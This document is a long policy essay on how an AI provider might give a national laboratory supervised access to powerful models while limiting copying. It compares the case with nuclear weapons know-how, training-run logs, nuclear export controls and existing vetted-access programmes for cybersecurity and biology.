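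The version of the study that MacKenzie reprinted in *Knowing Machines* draws on interviews with nearly fifty current and former staff of weapons laboratories, and on the history of the American programme and its successors. The first physicists expected the design work to be easy. In a short account in The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi recall that Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because its task would be too easy. The first plan for the laboratory provided for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, partly because practical matters that had looked simple were hard.

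The Soviet team had a detailed diagram and description of the American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but still took four years to produce a near copy, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original. The British had more than twenty Los Alamos veterans, who helped write a working manual from memory, but their bomb took five years. They had left the detailed results of many experiments behind and had to repeat the work. Even when they knew what a component should look like, they didn't necessarily know how to make it.

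The designers MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed said that even their best computer programs only approximated reality, and that as designers they relied on judgement they had formed by working beside experienced colleagues. Dennis writes that the American laboratories need about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapons designer, and that they had only about fifty such designers at the height of the Cold War.

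By 1991 Iraq had bought furnaces, presses and high-speed cameras from Western companies and collected much of the published knowledge, but it still had no nuclear weapon. One assessment that MacKenzie quotes calls its lack of skilled personnel its "nuclear Achilles heel". The shortage of skill was only part of the explanation, because an Israeli air raid in 1981 had also destroyed Iraq's easiest route to the material for a bomb.

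This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the lasers. MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that the years each programme took can't measure how hard the bomb was to design, because nearly every programme also had to produce its own nuclear material, and programmes differed in money and urgency. Their best comparison within one country is also flawed. Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, had access to the first laboratory's documents and its first two tests failed, but it had deliberately tried a different design. The interviewees may also have been biased, because those who opposed a ban on nuclear testing had reason to stress skills that only testing maintains. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that the few who favoured a ban didn't deny the role of tacit knowledge either.

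Livermore itself ran an experiment that counts against the thesis. Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* recounts that the lab recruited three young physicists who knew nothing about how nuclear weapons work and asked them to design one from unclassified information. They produced a design, which suggests that capable people can learn a lot by reading. But they didn't have to build the weapon, which is where the Soviet and British teams had most of their trouble.

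Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a weapons programme but will make it slower, costlier and more prone to early failures. This seems right, since several countries built the bomb without much personal contact with earlier builders. He adds that tacit knowledge doesn't always stay tacit. Biologists who first used the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, depended on a technician with "golden hands" to make it work. Manufacturers later built the skill into a machine that laboratories now buy.

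Spinardi (1998), in *Nuclear Weapons Experts*, observes that the content and importance of tacit knowledge are always open to debate, and that people's positions tend to follow their social interests. A provider that sells training or is under pressure to publish gains if others believe its know-how can't be written down. The laboratory's director should therefore ask for the written material first and find out how much can be learned from it.

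Skills also fade without use. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) includes the loss of tacit knowledge among the things that would make disarmament hard to reverse. Staff who spend a year with a provider's engineers will lose much of what they learned if they return to other work.

A finished AI model is much easier to copy than a laser or a bomb. One of the British laboratories gave up on building a laser and bought one, but owning it didn't give the laboratory the skill to make another. Someone who has a model's weights can copy them with one command and no skill. A shortage of know-how therefore slows down a rival who wants to build a model but does almost nothing to protect a model that already exists. It would be a mistake for a provider to guard its weights less carefully because bombs have been hard to copy.

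### What goes wrong in a training run

Building a large model also seems to depend on experience, although few developers have published a day-by-day record that would show how much. In 2022 Meta released its team's logbook for OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion weights that it built to match OpenAI's GPT-3. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes the main problems the team had. The team had taken most of its settings from OpenAI's published account of GPT-3, partly to lower the risk of instability.

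Hardware failures still disrupted the run, which used 992 chips. Over two months, they forced the team to restart it by hand at least 35 times and to take more than 100 machines out of service. The team estimates that the system restarted itself at least 70 more times. For each manual restart, engineers paused the training, ran tests to find the faulty machines, removed them and resumed from the last checkpoint.

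At other times the hardware was fine but the training was failing. When the loss, or prediction error, rose out of control, the team went back to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate, which sets how much each step changes the weights. They had to decide how far back to go. They noticed that two other measurements tended to go wrong at the same time as the loss: a scaling factor in the arithmetic dropped to zero, and the signals in the model's last layer surged. So they picked restart points at which both looked healthy.

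They tried other remedies while the run continued. They switched to a simpler method of adjusting the weights, but progress stalled, so they switched back. Resetting the scaling factor fixed only some of the divergences. Moving to a newer version of the training software helped.

A new team can now read all this, and the basic remedy can be stated in one sentence. OPT-175B is good evidence that explicit knowledge can help a lot. Meta's team didn't have GPT-3's weights, but its model roughly matched GPT-3 on 10 of 14 language tests. But the team was already experienced, and OpenAI's paper may not have been its only source, since researchers talk to one another and change employers. A group of beginners with the same paper would probably have done worse.

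The loss of PaLM, a large Google model, spiked about twenty times during training, and the engineers recovered by returning to an earlier checkpoint and skipping some of the data, according to the review of training logs in *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026). While BLOOM, the open project's model, was being trained, one or two chips failed each week, but the loss spiked only once and the model quickly recovered. *BLOOM* (2022) reports that the project needed less human intervention than comparable ones. Because runs vary so much, a team that has managed only one may have a poor idea of what to expect from the next.

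Hardware still took up much of the work in more recent projects. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes training a model with 65 billion weights on 480 chips. Something broke almost every week, and the failure of a single chip meant restarting the whole job. The team kept four spare machines ready and saved 360 checkpoints so that each failure wasted little time.

The Spanish project behind the Salamandra models was in a position closer to that of a national laboratory. According to the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), the team trained on a new computing cluster that was not yet in regular service, which made faulty chips and maintenance interruptions more likely. After the cluster opened to other users, the team's jobs had to queue. The model with 7 billion weights took 49 days to train, and the team expected one with 40 billion to take about 215 days. A government that buys a new supercomputer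 for its forty researchers should expect similar delays, and the provider's engineers can help with them without revealing anything about their own model.

Yi Tay, who left Google to co-found the start-up Reka, wrote in a 2024 essay that his team had the experience but had lost Google's infrastructure. The clusters it rented varied greatly in quality, and it couldn't afford to test every choice systematically, so it often relied on intuitions its members brought from earlier jobs.

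The laboratory's staff could learn from these accounts to save checkpoints often and keep spare machines. They would need practice to judge whether a spike will pass or the run is failing, and whether a remedy is worth a week of computing time. Small runs can provide some of that practice using little computing time. The OPT team, for instance, found that certain text collections made training less stable in a model with 1.3 billion weights, and left them out of the large model's training data.

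### Chips, published methods and AI teachers

The contrast between a file that conveys ability at once and a skill that takes years needs some qualification.

Running a model requires enough chips to hold its weights. The chips that Meta used for OPT-175B hold 80 gigabytes each, so a model of 1.05 terabytes would need 14 of them to store its weights, and more to answer many users at once. Most individuals could not meet this requirement, but a company or a national laboratory could. Training takes far more chips. Meta used 992 to train OPT-175B, about 200 times the five needed to store its weights at two bytes each. A shortage of chips therefore holds back someone who wants to build a model much more than someone who has obtained one. Someone who has the weights but too few chips can also keep the file until chips become cheaper.

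Published methods make it easier to learn how to train models. Teams have written down their settings, their remedies and sometimes their whole logbook, and companies now sell ready-made training recipes. Open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by only some months, which also suggests that methods spread, or that others rediscover them, fairly quickly. A laboratory that wants to train a model of modest size can probably get by with published material, some experienced recruits and patience. Companies have more reason to keep their newest methods secret, so a recipient that wants to approach the frontier will gain more from a provider's engineers.

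The last qualification is that a copied model could convey some know-how, because whoever holds the weights could ask it how to build another one. The best test so far of whether a model can teach practical skills is a biology study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to attempt tasks that together modelled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions or human help. Random assignment gave 76 of them access to the internet without AI models, and 77 access to the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

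Only four of the 77 people with AI models finished the core sequence of three tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with internet access but no AI models (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could have missed a large effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval for the AI group's success rate relative to the internet group's runs from about a quarter to 2.6 times.

The partial results somewhat favour the models. In growing cells, the core task with the highest success rate of the three, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had the higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Pooling all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to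 2.62. This suggests a modest benefit, but they chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

The models were least helpful when a task needed a specific, correct answer. They often gave participants the wrong DNA sequences and reagents for molecular cloning (inserting a piece of DNA into a carrier). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which fits Collins' finding that people learn a craft by watching someone do it.

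This evidence applies only loosely to the forty researchers. They are professionals, not novices, and building an AI model doesn't require manual lab skills. They would work on a computer, where a model can read the error logs and run the code itself, and current models are much stronger than those of mid-2025. These differences suggest that an AI teacher would help the researchers more than it helped the students, though we can't tell from the trial how much more. Studies of people learning to program with AI are a closer match.

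The researchers might also let the model do the work instead of learning to do it themselves. If a model could choose training data and fix failing training runs by itself, anyone who held it could build a successor without first learning how, and a leaked model file would harm its owner much more than it does today.

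## What earlier supervised transfers of technology show

Governments and companies have tried to teach a partner to use a powerful technology without enabling it to build its own. Most of the cases come from nuclear exports. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison object that AI has uses throughout the economy, is digital and hard to detect, and comes largely from private companies. Hatz accepts these differences but still finds the comparison useful, because it can also show which nuclear policies would fail for AI.

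### India's research reactor

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed sharing nuclear technology with other countries for peaceful purposes. Under the resulting programme, Atoms for Peace, the United States supplied research reactors and fuel and trained foreign scientists. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 to promote civil nuclear technology and to inspect it.

Canada and the United States gave India nuclear technology on unusually generous terms and withheld very little. Canada agreed in 1956 to build India a research reactor near Bombay, and the United States supplied the heavy water it needed. The reactor, called CIRUS, started up in 1960. Indian engineers ran it and made fuel for it, and over two decades more than a thousand Indian scientists trained in the United States. India promised to use the reactor and the heavy water only for peaceful purposes,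 but neither supplier had secured a right to inspect.

In the 1960s India built a plant to extract plutonium from the CIRUS reactor's spent fuel. Canada's prime minister warned India in 1971 that Canada would regard any nuclear explosion as a breach of the agreement, but India did not accept that interpretation. In May 1974 India exploded a device containing plutonium from the reactor and called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. Canada broke off nuclear cooperation, but India kept the reactor and ran it until 2010.

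Suppliers then tightened their terms. According to *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017), the United States decided in 1978 to export only to countries that accepted safeguards (inspections and other checks) on all their nuclear facilities, including those it hadn't supplied. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an organisation of exporting countries, followed in 1992. Under the current American system, described in *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Congressional Research Service, 2026), the government must conclude a framework agreement with a country before exporting reactors, their critical parts or fuel to it. Congress reviews the agreement, and the law sets criteria for ending cooperation.

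An AI provider could easily repeat Canada's mistake. A promise to use a model "for research only" is about as vague as a promise of peaceful use, since training a competing model is also research. The agreement needs to name the forbidden acts and give the provider a way to check for them.

The IAEA supervises the help it gives countries through its technical cooperation programme, and its board once cancelled some projects in Iran and suspended others. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Technical Cooperation* reports that Cuba, Indonesia, Syria and other developing countries complained that the programme was becoming a political tool. Western diplomats replied that the board couldn't support projects that might lead to the spread of nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty guarantees its members' right to peaceful nuclear technology, so recipients had grounds to see the help as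 owed to them. A government that wants an international body to grant access to AI models should expect the same dispute the first time the body refuses someone.

### Did civil help lead to weapons programmes?

Political scientists have tried to establish whether CIRUS was typical. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) compiled more than 2,000 bilateral civil nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving civil help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to complete one, especially if they also faced security threats. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor raised the likelihood.

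Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, studied the IAEA's technical cooperation, which they call the most widely available source of nuclear assistance. They found that countries receiving IAEA help with the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel, were more likely to seek weapons. Hymans (2011), however, argues that civil cooperation may often hamper a developing country's capacity to build weapons.

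Associations like these are hard to interpret. A government already considering a bomb has good reason to sign civil agreements, so its interest in weapons may come before the help. A country can also sign an agreement without receiving anything. Miller points out that more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements related to nuclear power but never began building a power reactor.

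Miller therefore recorded whether each country had a power reactor in each year from 1954 to 2000, and whether it began to pursue nuclear weapons the following year. Each figure in the last column of this table is his annual rate multiplied by his number of observations.

| Country's situation in a given year | Observations | Annual chance of starting a weapons programme | Programmes started |
|---|---|---|---|
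| No power reactor operating | 5,606 | 0.25% | 14 |
| Power reactor operating | 592 | 0.17% | 1 |
| None operating or under construction | 5,418 | 0.20% | 11 |
| Operating or under construction | 780 | 0.51% | 4 |

When reactors under construction are counted, countries with a nuclear energy programme were about two and a half times as likely to start a weapons programme as countries without one. But the higher rate depends on four cases, and one of them, Iran, is doubtful because it had suspended work on its reactor when it began its weapons programme. Without Iran, the result is far from statistically significant.

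Countries with reactors also tend to be richer and more industrialised, which itself makes weapons easier to build. Miller ran nine statistical models, combining three measures of an energy programme with three sets of controls. Energy programmes were associated with lower odds of seeking weapons in seven of the models, but the effect was not distinguishable from zero at the 95% level in any of the nine. In the model that used the broadest measure and controlled for wealth and industry, the odds were 40% higher for countries with an energy programme and about seven times as high for countries with basic industrial capacity. He concedes that his tests have limited statistical power because countries so rarely seek weapons, so they could have missed a moderate effect.

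Nuclear energy programmes made little difference to success either. Four of the nine countries that had one when their pursuit of weapons ended (or in 2017, for two countries that may still be trying) got the bomb, compared with three of the eight without one.

Miller agrees that a nuclear energy programme makes a country technically more capable of building a bomb, but he thinks two political effects offset this. First, the programme attracts scrutiny, because foreign suppliers and inspectors visit and intelligence agencies know which sites and scientists to watch. Second, it gives the country something to lose, because suppliers could cut off its fuel if it were caught building a bomb. When he wrote, thirty-one countries ran nuclear energy programmes, but only twelve made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, and eleven of those belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Iraq avoided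 the scrutiny in the 1980s by acquiring enrichment technology in secret, without an energy programme. American intelligence had expected it to need a foreign reactor and underestimated its progress.

This answers Fuhrmann only in part. Miller deliberately left out training and research reactors, such as CIRUS, saying that a link between general nuclear know-how and weapons would be close to a tautology. The laboratory with forty researchers resembles a research programme more than a power industry, so Fuhrmann's warning about training applies to it more directly than Miller's reassurance does. The two findings are compatible, though. Teaching makes a recipient more capable. Whether it then builds what the supplier fears depends on its motives, how closely others are watching and how much it would lose if they cut it off, and a provider can influence at least the last two.

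### Centrifuges the buyer can't open

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas at high speed, which concentrates the isotope that reactors and bombs use. Reactor fuel needs far less enrichment than a bomb does, but the same kind of machine can produce uranium for either.

Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany pooled their centrifuge work in 1970 and formed a company, Urenco. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, began working for a Dutch subcontractor on the project in 1972. He had access to the enrichment plant at Almelo, and his employer asked him to translate German documents on an advanced centrifuge. He left for Pakistan in December 1975 with designs and the names of the companies that made the parts. Pakistan was making weapons-grade uranium within about ten years, and it tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Khan's network also sold centrifuge technology to Iran,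 Libya and North Korea.

Khan took experience as well as documents, having spent more than three years among people who were getting centrifuges to work. Libya bought designs and parts from his network but still had no working enrichment plant when it gave up its programme in 2003. Urenco's partners had guarded the technology as a state secret, but they lost it through a trusted insider with an ordinary job. An AI provider should worry more about that kind of leak than about the forty researchers, because its own contractors may have wider access and draw less attention.

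Urenco's technology now also goes to buyers who don't learn how it is designed or made. The company's plant in New Mexico, which opened in 2010, uses centrifuges supplied as "black boxes", the industry's term. A separate European company makes them and keeps the design and manufacturing knowledge. American operators feed in the gas, control the process and draw off the enriched uranium, under an American licence. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group made this a general guideline, asking exporters of enrichment equipment to avoid passing on design and manufacturing technology where they can, and to supply the equipment under conditions that don't allow copying.

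The arrangement has produced large amounts of enriched uranium without teaching the operators to make centrifuges. It also limits what the United States can do with a plant on its own soil, because Urenco's technology can be used only for peaceful purposes. The American government also wants enriched uranium for military purposes, so it has paid to develop its own centrifuge. A country that accepts a sealed system should likewise expect to have to develop its own if it later needs to do something the supplier forbids.

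Sealing does not stop buyers who would rather build their own centrifuges. Miller cites research by Scott Kemp, which found that a country with fairly modest technical skills could develop centrifuges on its own, and that most countries that did so escaped detection while doing it. A sealed supply therefore works best for a customer who mainly wants the product.

### Training Australia's submariners

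AUKUS, the security partnership of Australia, Britain and the United States, comes closest to what the laboratory's director has in mind. Australia has no nuclear power industry and has never operated a nuclear-powered submarine. Under the plan the partners announced in March 2023, Australia will buy at least three American submarines from the early 2030s and then build a new class designed with Britain, with the first Australian-built boat due in the early 2040s.

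Training began years before the first delivery. Australian sailors attend the US Navy's nuclear schools and serve on American and British submarines, and Australian civilians work in the partners' shipyards. The first three Australian officers graduated from the American nuclear power school in 2023. In 2024 Australian sailors helped maintain an American submarine in Western Australia. From 2027 the partners plan to rotate their own submarines through a base near Perth, where Australians can practise supporting them.

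The reactors for Australia's submarines will come as complete, welded units with enough fuel for the life of the submarine. Australia has committed not to enrich uranium, reprocess spent fuel or make reactor fuel for the programme. Its crews will therefore learn how to start and run a reactor, recognise faults and deal with emergencies, but not how to make its fuel. The American and British navies supervise the training, and Australia is building up its own naval nuclear regulator. The IAEA has to agree on how to verify nuclear material inside a warship.

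The partners can still back out. Their agreement on naval nuclear propulsion lets any of them withdraw with a year's notice, and before a sale, the American president must assure Congress that it won't weaken the US submarine force. Meanwhile, Australia is spending money on bases, shipyards and staff that would be worth much less without the submarines.

It is too early to know whether Australians will be able to run the boats without help, because the first sale is still years away. The lesson is also limited because the United States is so selective about who receives this technology. American officials said in 2021 that it had shared it only once before, with Britain in 1958. Still, the plan shows that three governments think crews need several years under experienced supervisors before they take charge of a reactor, even one they will never open. A provider that offered the forty researchers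 a two-week course would be assuming that a powerful AI system is much easier to handle than a reactor.

### Reading source code under supervision

Microsoft started its Government Security Program in 2003, when some governments worried that Windows contained back doors and were considering free alternatives. Officials from participating governments may read the source code, the instructions programmers write to create the software. From 2014 Microsoft also opened centres, first in Redmond and later in cities including Brussels, Singapore and Beijing, where officials examine the code on the company's machines with the company's tools. They may look for flaws, but they can't take the code away or build a product from it.

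Viewing didn't always produce trust. China joined in 2003 but barred Windows 8 from central government purchases in 2014. Microsoft later worked with a Chinese state-owned company on a special government edition of Windows 10.

In 2004, part of the source code for two older versions of Windows leaked onto the internet, and investigators traced it to a commercial partner that held its own copy under licence. Microsoft said it had found no connection to the government programme. One incident doesn't prove that viewing rooms are safe, but a visitor to one would have had to remember or photograph the code, whereas a partner with a copy could leak whole files.

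Britain tried a more demanding version with Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment. From 2010, staff with British security clearance examined the company's code at a centre that Huawei paid for. In 2018 the centre's oversight board could offer only limited assurance, partly because the examiners couldn't confirm that the code they had read was the code running in British networks. An AI developer could face the same problem, since a provider might show it one version of a model and serve another.

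A viewing room would suit training code, settings and logs much better than model weights, which nobody can read as they would read a program. In a week of supervised reading, the laboratory's staff might learn how the provider diagnosed its failing runs, which is harder to learn from the finished model. The provider would have to assume that the staff will remember the main points, since Britain's Los Alamos veterans wrote a working manual for the bomb from memory.

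### Helping a rival with safety

Safety expertise can be hard to share, even though both sides benefit when the recipient avoids an accident. In a 2024 study, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding examined American attempts to share nuclear safety and security technology with the Soviet Union, and later Russia, and with China. According to Hatz's summary, the outcome depended on how complex the technology was and how much the two sides trusted each other. For the more complex technologies, engineers had to cooperate closely as well as share information, and each side risked exposing sensitive information.

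A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from using a nuclear weapon without a code. In the early 1960s, American officials let the Soviet Union know about the general idea, which revealed little. Helping a rival fit such a lock reveals more, because the helper needs to know something about the rival's warhead, and the rival sees how the lock works and perhaps how to defeat it. The United States later turned down China's request for help with these locks and decided against giving them to Pakistan, where officials suspected that an American lock might hide a switch for disabling their weapons.

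Trust can also break down after the teaching has started. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes China as a latecomer eager to learn and the United States as pre-eminent in every field they worked on together, from nuclear science to security. In 2016 the two countries opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing. Strategic competition has since derailed their official work on nuclear security, according to NTI (2026), an American non-profit group, but China has kept the building and whatever its staff learned. NTI reports that experts from both sides still met at the centre in July 2026.

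Researchers have begun to apply this reasoning to AI. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that joint safety research could advance a rival's capabilities, reveal sensitive information or create opportunities for harm. One of its examples is testing whether a model can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Designing a good test requires knowing which steps are difficult and which answers would help an attacker, so someone who learns to design the test learns some of that too.

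The laboratory's director should therefore expect providers to give general advice freely, such as how to keep an incident log or when to call in an outside reviewer, but to be more reluctant to give hands-on help with the hardest tests. The staff would struggle to replace that hands-on help by reading.

### Applying the precedents to a file

Because their goods are physical, nuclear suppliers can count them, seal them, stop refuelling them and sometimes take them back. An AI provider has rough equivalents for most of these controls while it keeps a model on its own servers, but it loses several of them once it hands over a copy of the weights.

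| Control over nuclear equipment | Model on the provider's servers | Copy on the recipient's machines |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count the material | Logs record every request | Nobody can show that there is no second copy |
| The buyer can't open the machine | The weights stay hidden | The weights stay hidden only if special hardware, such as a secure enclave, protects them |
| The buyer needs more fuel | The provider can stop the service | The file never runs out, though it goes out of date |
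| The supplier takes the equipment back | The provider closes the accounts | The recipient can delete the file but can't prove that it kept no other |
| Trainees work under experienced operators | Possible | Possible |

A model reveals more to its recipient than a sealed centrifuge does, even if the model stays on the provider's servers. The recipient could use the model's answers to train its own model, a process called distillation, whereas enriched uranium doesn't show how to build a centrifuge. The provider therefore has to monitor the model's outputs as well as who has access to it.

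Khan's stolen drawings were useful only to someone who could find the suppliers, make the parts and keep the machines running, which took Pakistan years. A thief with enough chips could use a stolen AI model without that delay.

Miller's first restraint, attention from outside, depends on whether outsiders can detect what the recipient is doing. Inspectors or intelligence agencies have some chance of noticing a large training run because it needs thousands of chips and a great deal of power, but copying a file needs neither. This is one reason several proposals in Hatz's review would control chips as nuclear treaties control uranium and plutonium. "Chips for Peace", which Cullen O'Keefe modelled on Eisenhower's programme, would have countries regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and together restrict the supply of essential inputs to countries that stay out. The laboratory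 would then need its government to be a member to get either hardware or access.

Miller's second restraint, the fear of losing supply, works for AI as long as the recipient needs the provider's next model or its engineers. It weakens as open-weight models improve, because a recipient that loses access can switch to one of them. The provider also has to use this dependence carefully. In another work that Hatz reviews, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the American plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. They expect rivals to raise the same objection to AI proposals that lock in one country's lead. A national laboratory may well accept inspections and a ban on copying, but it has less reason to accept terms that make it a permanent customer. If the provider insists on such terms, the recipient's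 government may decide to build its own systems.

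## Choosing who is admitted and for what work

A provider that agrees to help a developer must still decide which people to admit and what they may do. Providers already vet outsiders in cybersecurity and biology, where the abilities that help a defender or a drug researcher would also help an attacker. The laboratory's director can learn from those programmes what questions to expect. However, the programmes don't cover learning to build AI, and providers' ordinary terms forbid customers from using a model to develop a competing one.

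### Programmes that already vet outsiders

Anthropic offers its strongest models in two versions with identical weights. Anyone can buy Fable, which has extra safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Mythos has some of those safeguards relaxed and is available only to vetted users.

Anthropic itself chose the first Mythos users. In April 2026 it offered an early version to Project Glasswing, a group of partners that maintain important software and infrastructure. They included Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all develop their own AI models. In June Anthropic launched Mythos 5 through the same group, in collaboration with the US government. These partners were a sensible choice for a defensive tool because fixing a widely used program protects everyone who runs it. By that criterion, there would have been little reason to include a laboratory still learning to build such models.

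Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out detailed rules under which outsiders can now apply for access. In October 2026 the company replaced a single level of access with three tiers.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised attacks on systems, writing attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
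| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Limit on users | None by default | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Anthropic is moving Glasswing's members into the Specialized tier without making them reapply for current models. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every new applicant for that tier.

Biologists have a similar route, the Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic reported in *Made with Fable 5.1*, the launch post for its September 2026 models, that the first participants had enrolled and that it planned to admit more. It also offers a narrower exception through some grants. Anthropic told applicants for rare-disease research credits that projects likely to trigger the biology filters might be eligible for exemptions.

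OpenAI announced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Individuals can verify their identity, and companies can request access for whole teams. For biology, OpenAI runs one programme for vetted organisations and another for selected institutions that already have service agreements with it. The second, described in OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, gives members more detailed answers on topics that could help or harm, but OpenAI still blocks anything associated with weapons.

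### Checking who is applying

Admission starts with an identity check. Anthropic asks an individual for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number, and one of its account administrators must submit the application. OpenAI likewise asks for proof that the applicant may apply on the organisation's behalf. A national laboratory would easily pass these checks.

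The next check is whether the organisation does the work it claims. For Red Team Access, a security firm can show an accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm with neither needs a registration at least a year old, at least two testers with recognised certificates, and a report, contract or client reference from the past year. A government team names its leader, gives its size, and supplies certificates, published work or an edited test report. Anthropic prefers evidence it can confirm in a public register and usually won't accept a LinkedIn profile.

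All this evidence shows that an applicant is already competent, which a developer seeking access in order to learn can't fully prove. A provider that copied the rules would turn away the developers with the most to learn. It could instead ask each applicant which small models its staff have trained, how much computing time it has secured, and which senior person will take responsibility for its work.

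Anthropic also considers where an organisation operates. The October version of its rules lists the legal environment and the risk that someone could divert the model's abilities or compel access. Anthropic takes more care with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. A national laboratory could have trouble on all of these points, since its own government may be able to order it to hand over what it has. The director should find out what the law allows before applying, and offer the provider a commitment from the ministry if the law leaves the matter open.

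### Agreeing on the work

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires the research purpose to fit the applicant's institutional mission and restricts members to the work described in their approved application. Eligible work ranges widely, from vaccine development to supervised teaching, so much of the restriction comes from the applicant's own description, and a vague one would restrict members very little.

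Anthropic distinguishes between work an applicant does for itself and work it does for its customers. A member of the cyber programme may test its own systems but needs separate approval for each service it sells. In an approved managed service, the member's staff run the model and review the results. The customer receives a finished product, such as a report, and never sees the model's raw answers.

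This distinction would work well for the forty researchers. Their agreement could let them use the model on named projects inside the laboratory and require approval before they ran it for another ministry or a domestic start-up. A purpose such as "practise finding faults in our own 7-billion-weight model" is also much easier for both sides to check than "for research".

### The applicant's own security

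A careless recipient can let strangers use the model, so providers set conditions on how applicants protect their accounts. For Defense Access, an organisation must attest that it uses multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and that it replaces its API keys at least every seven days. An API key is a code that lets a program use the model, and anyone who steals one can use it until it expires. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will also require phishing-resistant authentication and stop accepting long-lived keys in this tier.

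The higher tiers add background checks, devices that the organisation controls, and limits on outgoing network traffic. An attestation is only the applicant's word, but a false one gives the provider good grounds to remove the applicant. Anthropic's software enforces some of the conditions directly. A workspace on its developer platform stays inactive until it meets the requirements, and an organisation that exceeds its user limit loses access in every workspace until it is back within the limit.

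OpenAI pays more attention to the applicant's staff. Its biology terms list channels for reporting misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, and a named person responsible for handling insider threats. Members must report any suspected misuse or unauthorised access to OpenAI within 24 hours. A new laboratory could set up these arrangements in a few weeks, and would need them for a powerful model of its own.

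Data retention is harder to agree on. To look for misuse, Anthropic requires it from members of the cyber programme, except organisations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models. Retention gives a foreign company a record of a laboratory's unpublished research. If the laboratory wants to build models, it also lets a possible competitor see which methods the laboratory is trying.

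Anthropic is introducing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a compromise for businesses in which the records stay in cloud storage that the customer controls. By default, the customer also does any human review. This protects a laboratory's secrets but leaves the laboratory largely supervising itself, and a provider worried about copying may not accept that. An outside reviewer trusted by both sides could read the flagged records instead.

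### Conflicts of interest

A security firm's loyalties are fairly easy to establish from its client list. This is harder with a developer, because the person who signs the application may not be the one who benefits. A laboratory could be linked to a ministry that plans a national model, work with a university that has a start-up, and employ researchers who consult for a rival company. The provider should ask about each of these and about where the staff are likely to work after the project, since a researcher who leaves for a competitor will take along whatever the provider's engineers taught them.

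A conflict of interest needn't rule an applicant out. The provider could exclude one partner from the project, or keep a researcher with a second job away from discussions of training methods, but it has to know about the conflict in advance. OpenAI's biology terms treat a false statement in the application, or a failure to report a change, as a material breach. A developer's agreement could apply the same rule to funding and partners.

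### The level granted, and renewal

An applicant can be given less access than it requested. When an organisation applies for one of Anthropic's higher tiers and qualifies for a lower one, it gets the lower tier while the review continues. Anthropic advises organisations with several tiers to keep them separate and give the highest to the small group whose work is still blocked at the lower tiers. Under that advice, perhaps five of the forty researchers would test a model with relaxed safeguards while the other thirty-five used the ordinary version.

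Anthropic's rules do not set a date by which members must reapply. The company can review, narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI reserves broader powers in its biology programme. It can suspend or end access without a refund whenever it considers this necessary to protect its services or business, and it can change the terms by posting new ones.

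Open-ended access suits a hospital or a bank, whose business will probably be the same in two years. A developer's position changes faster, and what it learns through supervised access changes it further. A yearly renewal would let the provider check whether the developer had become a competitor, and would give the developer a chance to ask for more access. A large chip purchase, a new funder or a plan to sell a model could bring the review forward. The agreement should specify what happens to unfinished projects if the provider declines to renew, or the developer will be reluctant to start long ones.

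### Credits without special access

Safety researchers have a separate route that offers much less access. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) describes free API credits, normally $1,000, for work on safety and alignment topics that the company considers a high priority. Members get the standard models and are not exempt from the usage policy. If their tests of a model's safeguards violate this policy often enough, Anthropic can act against them as it would against any customer.

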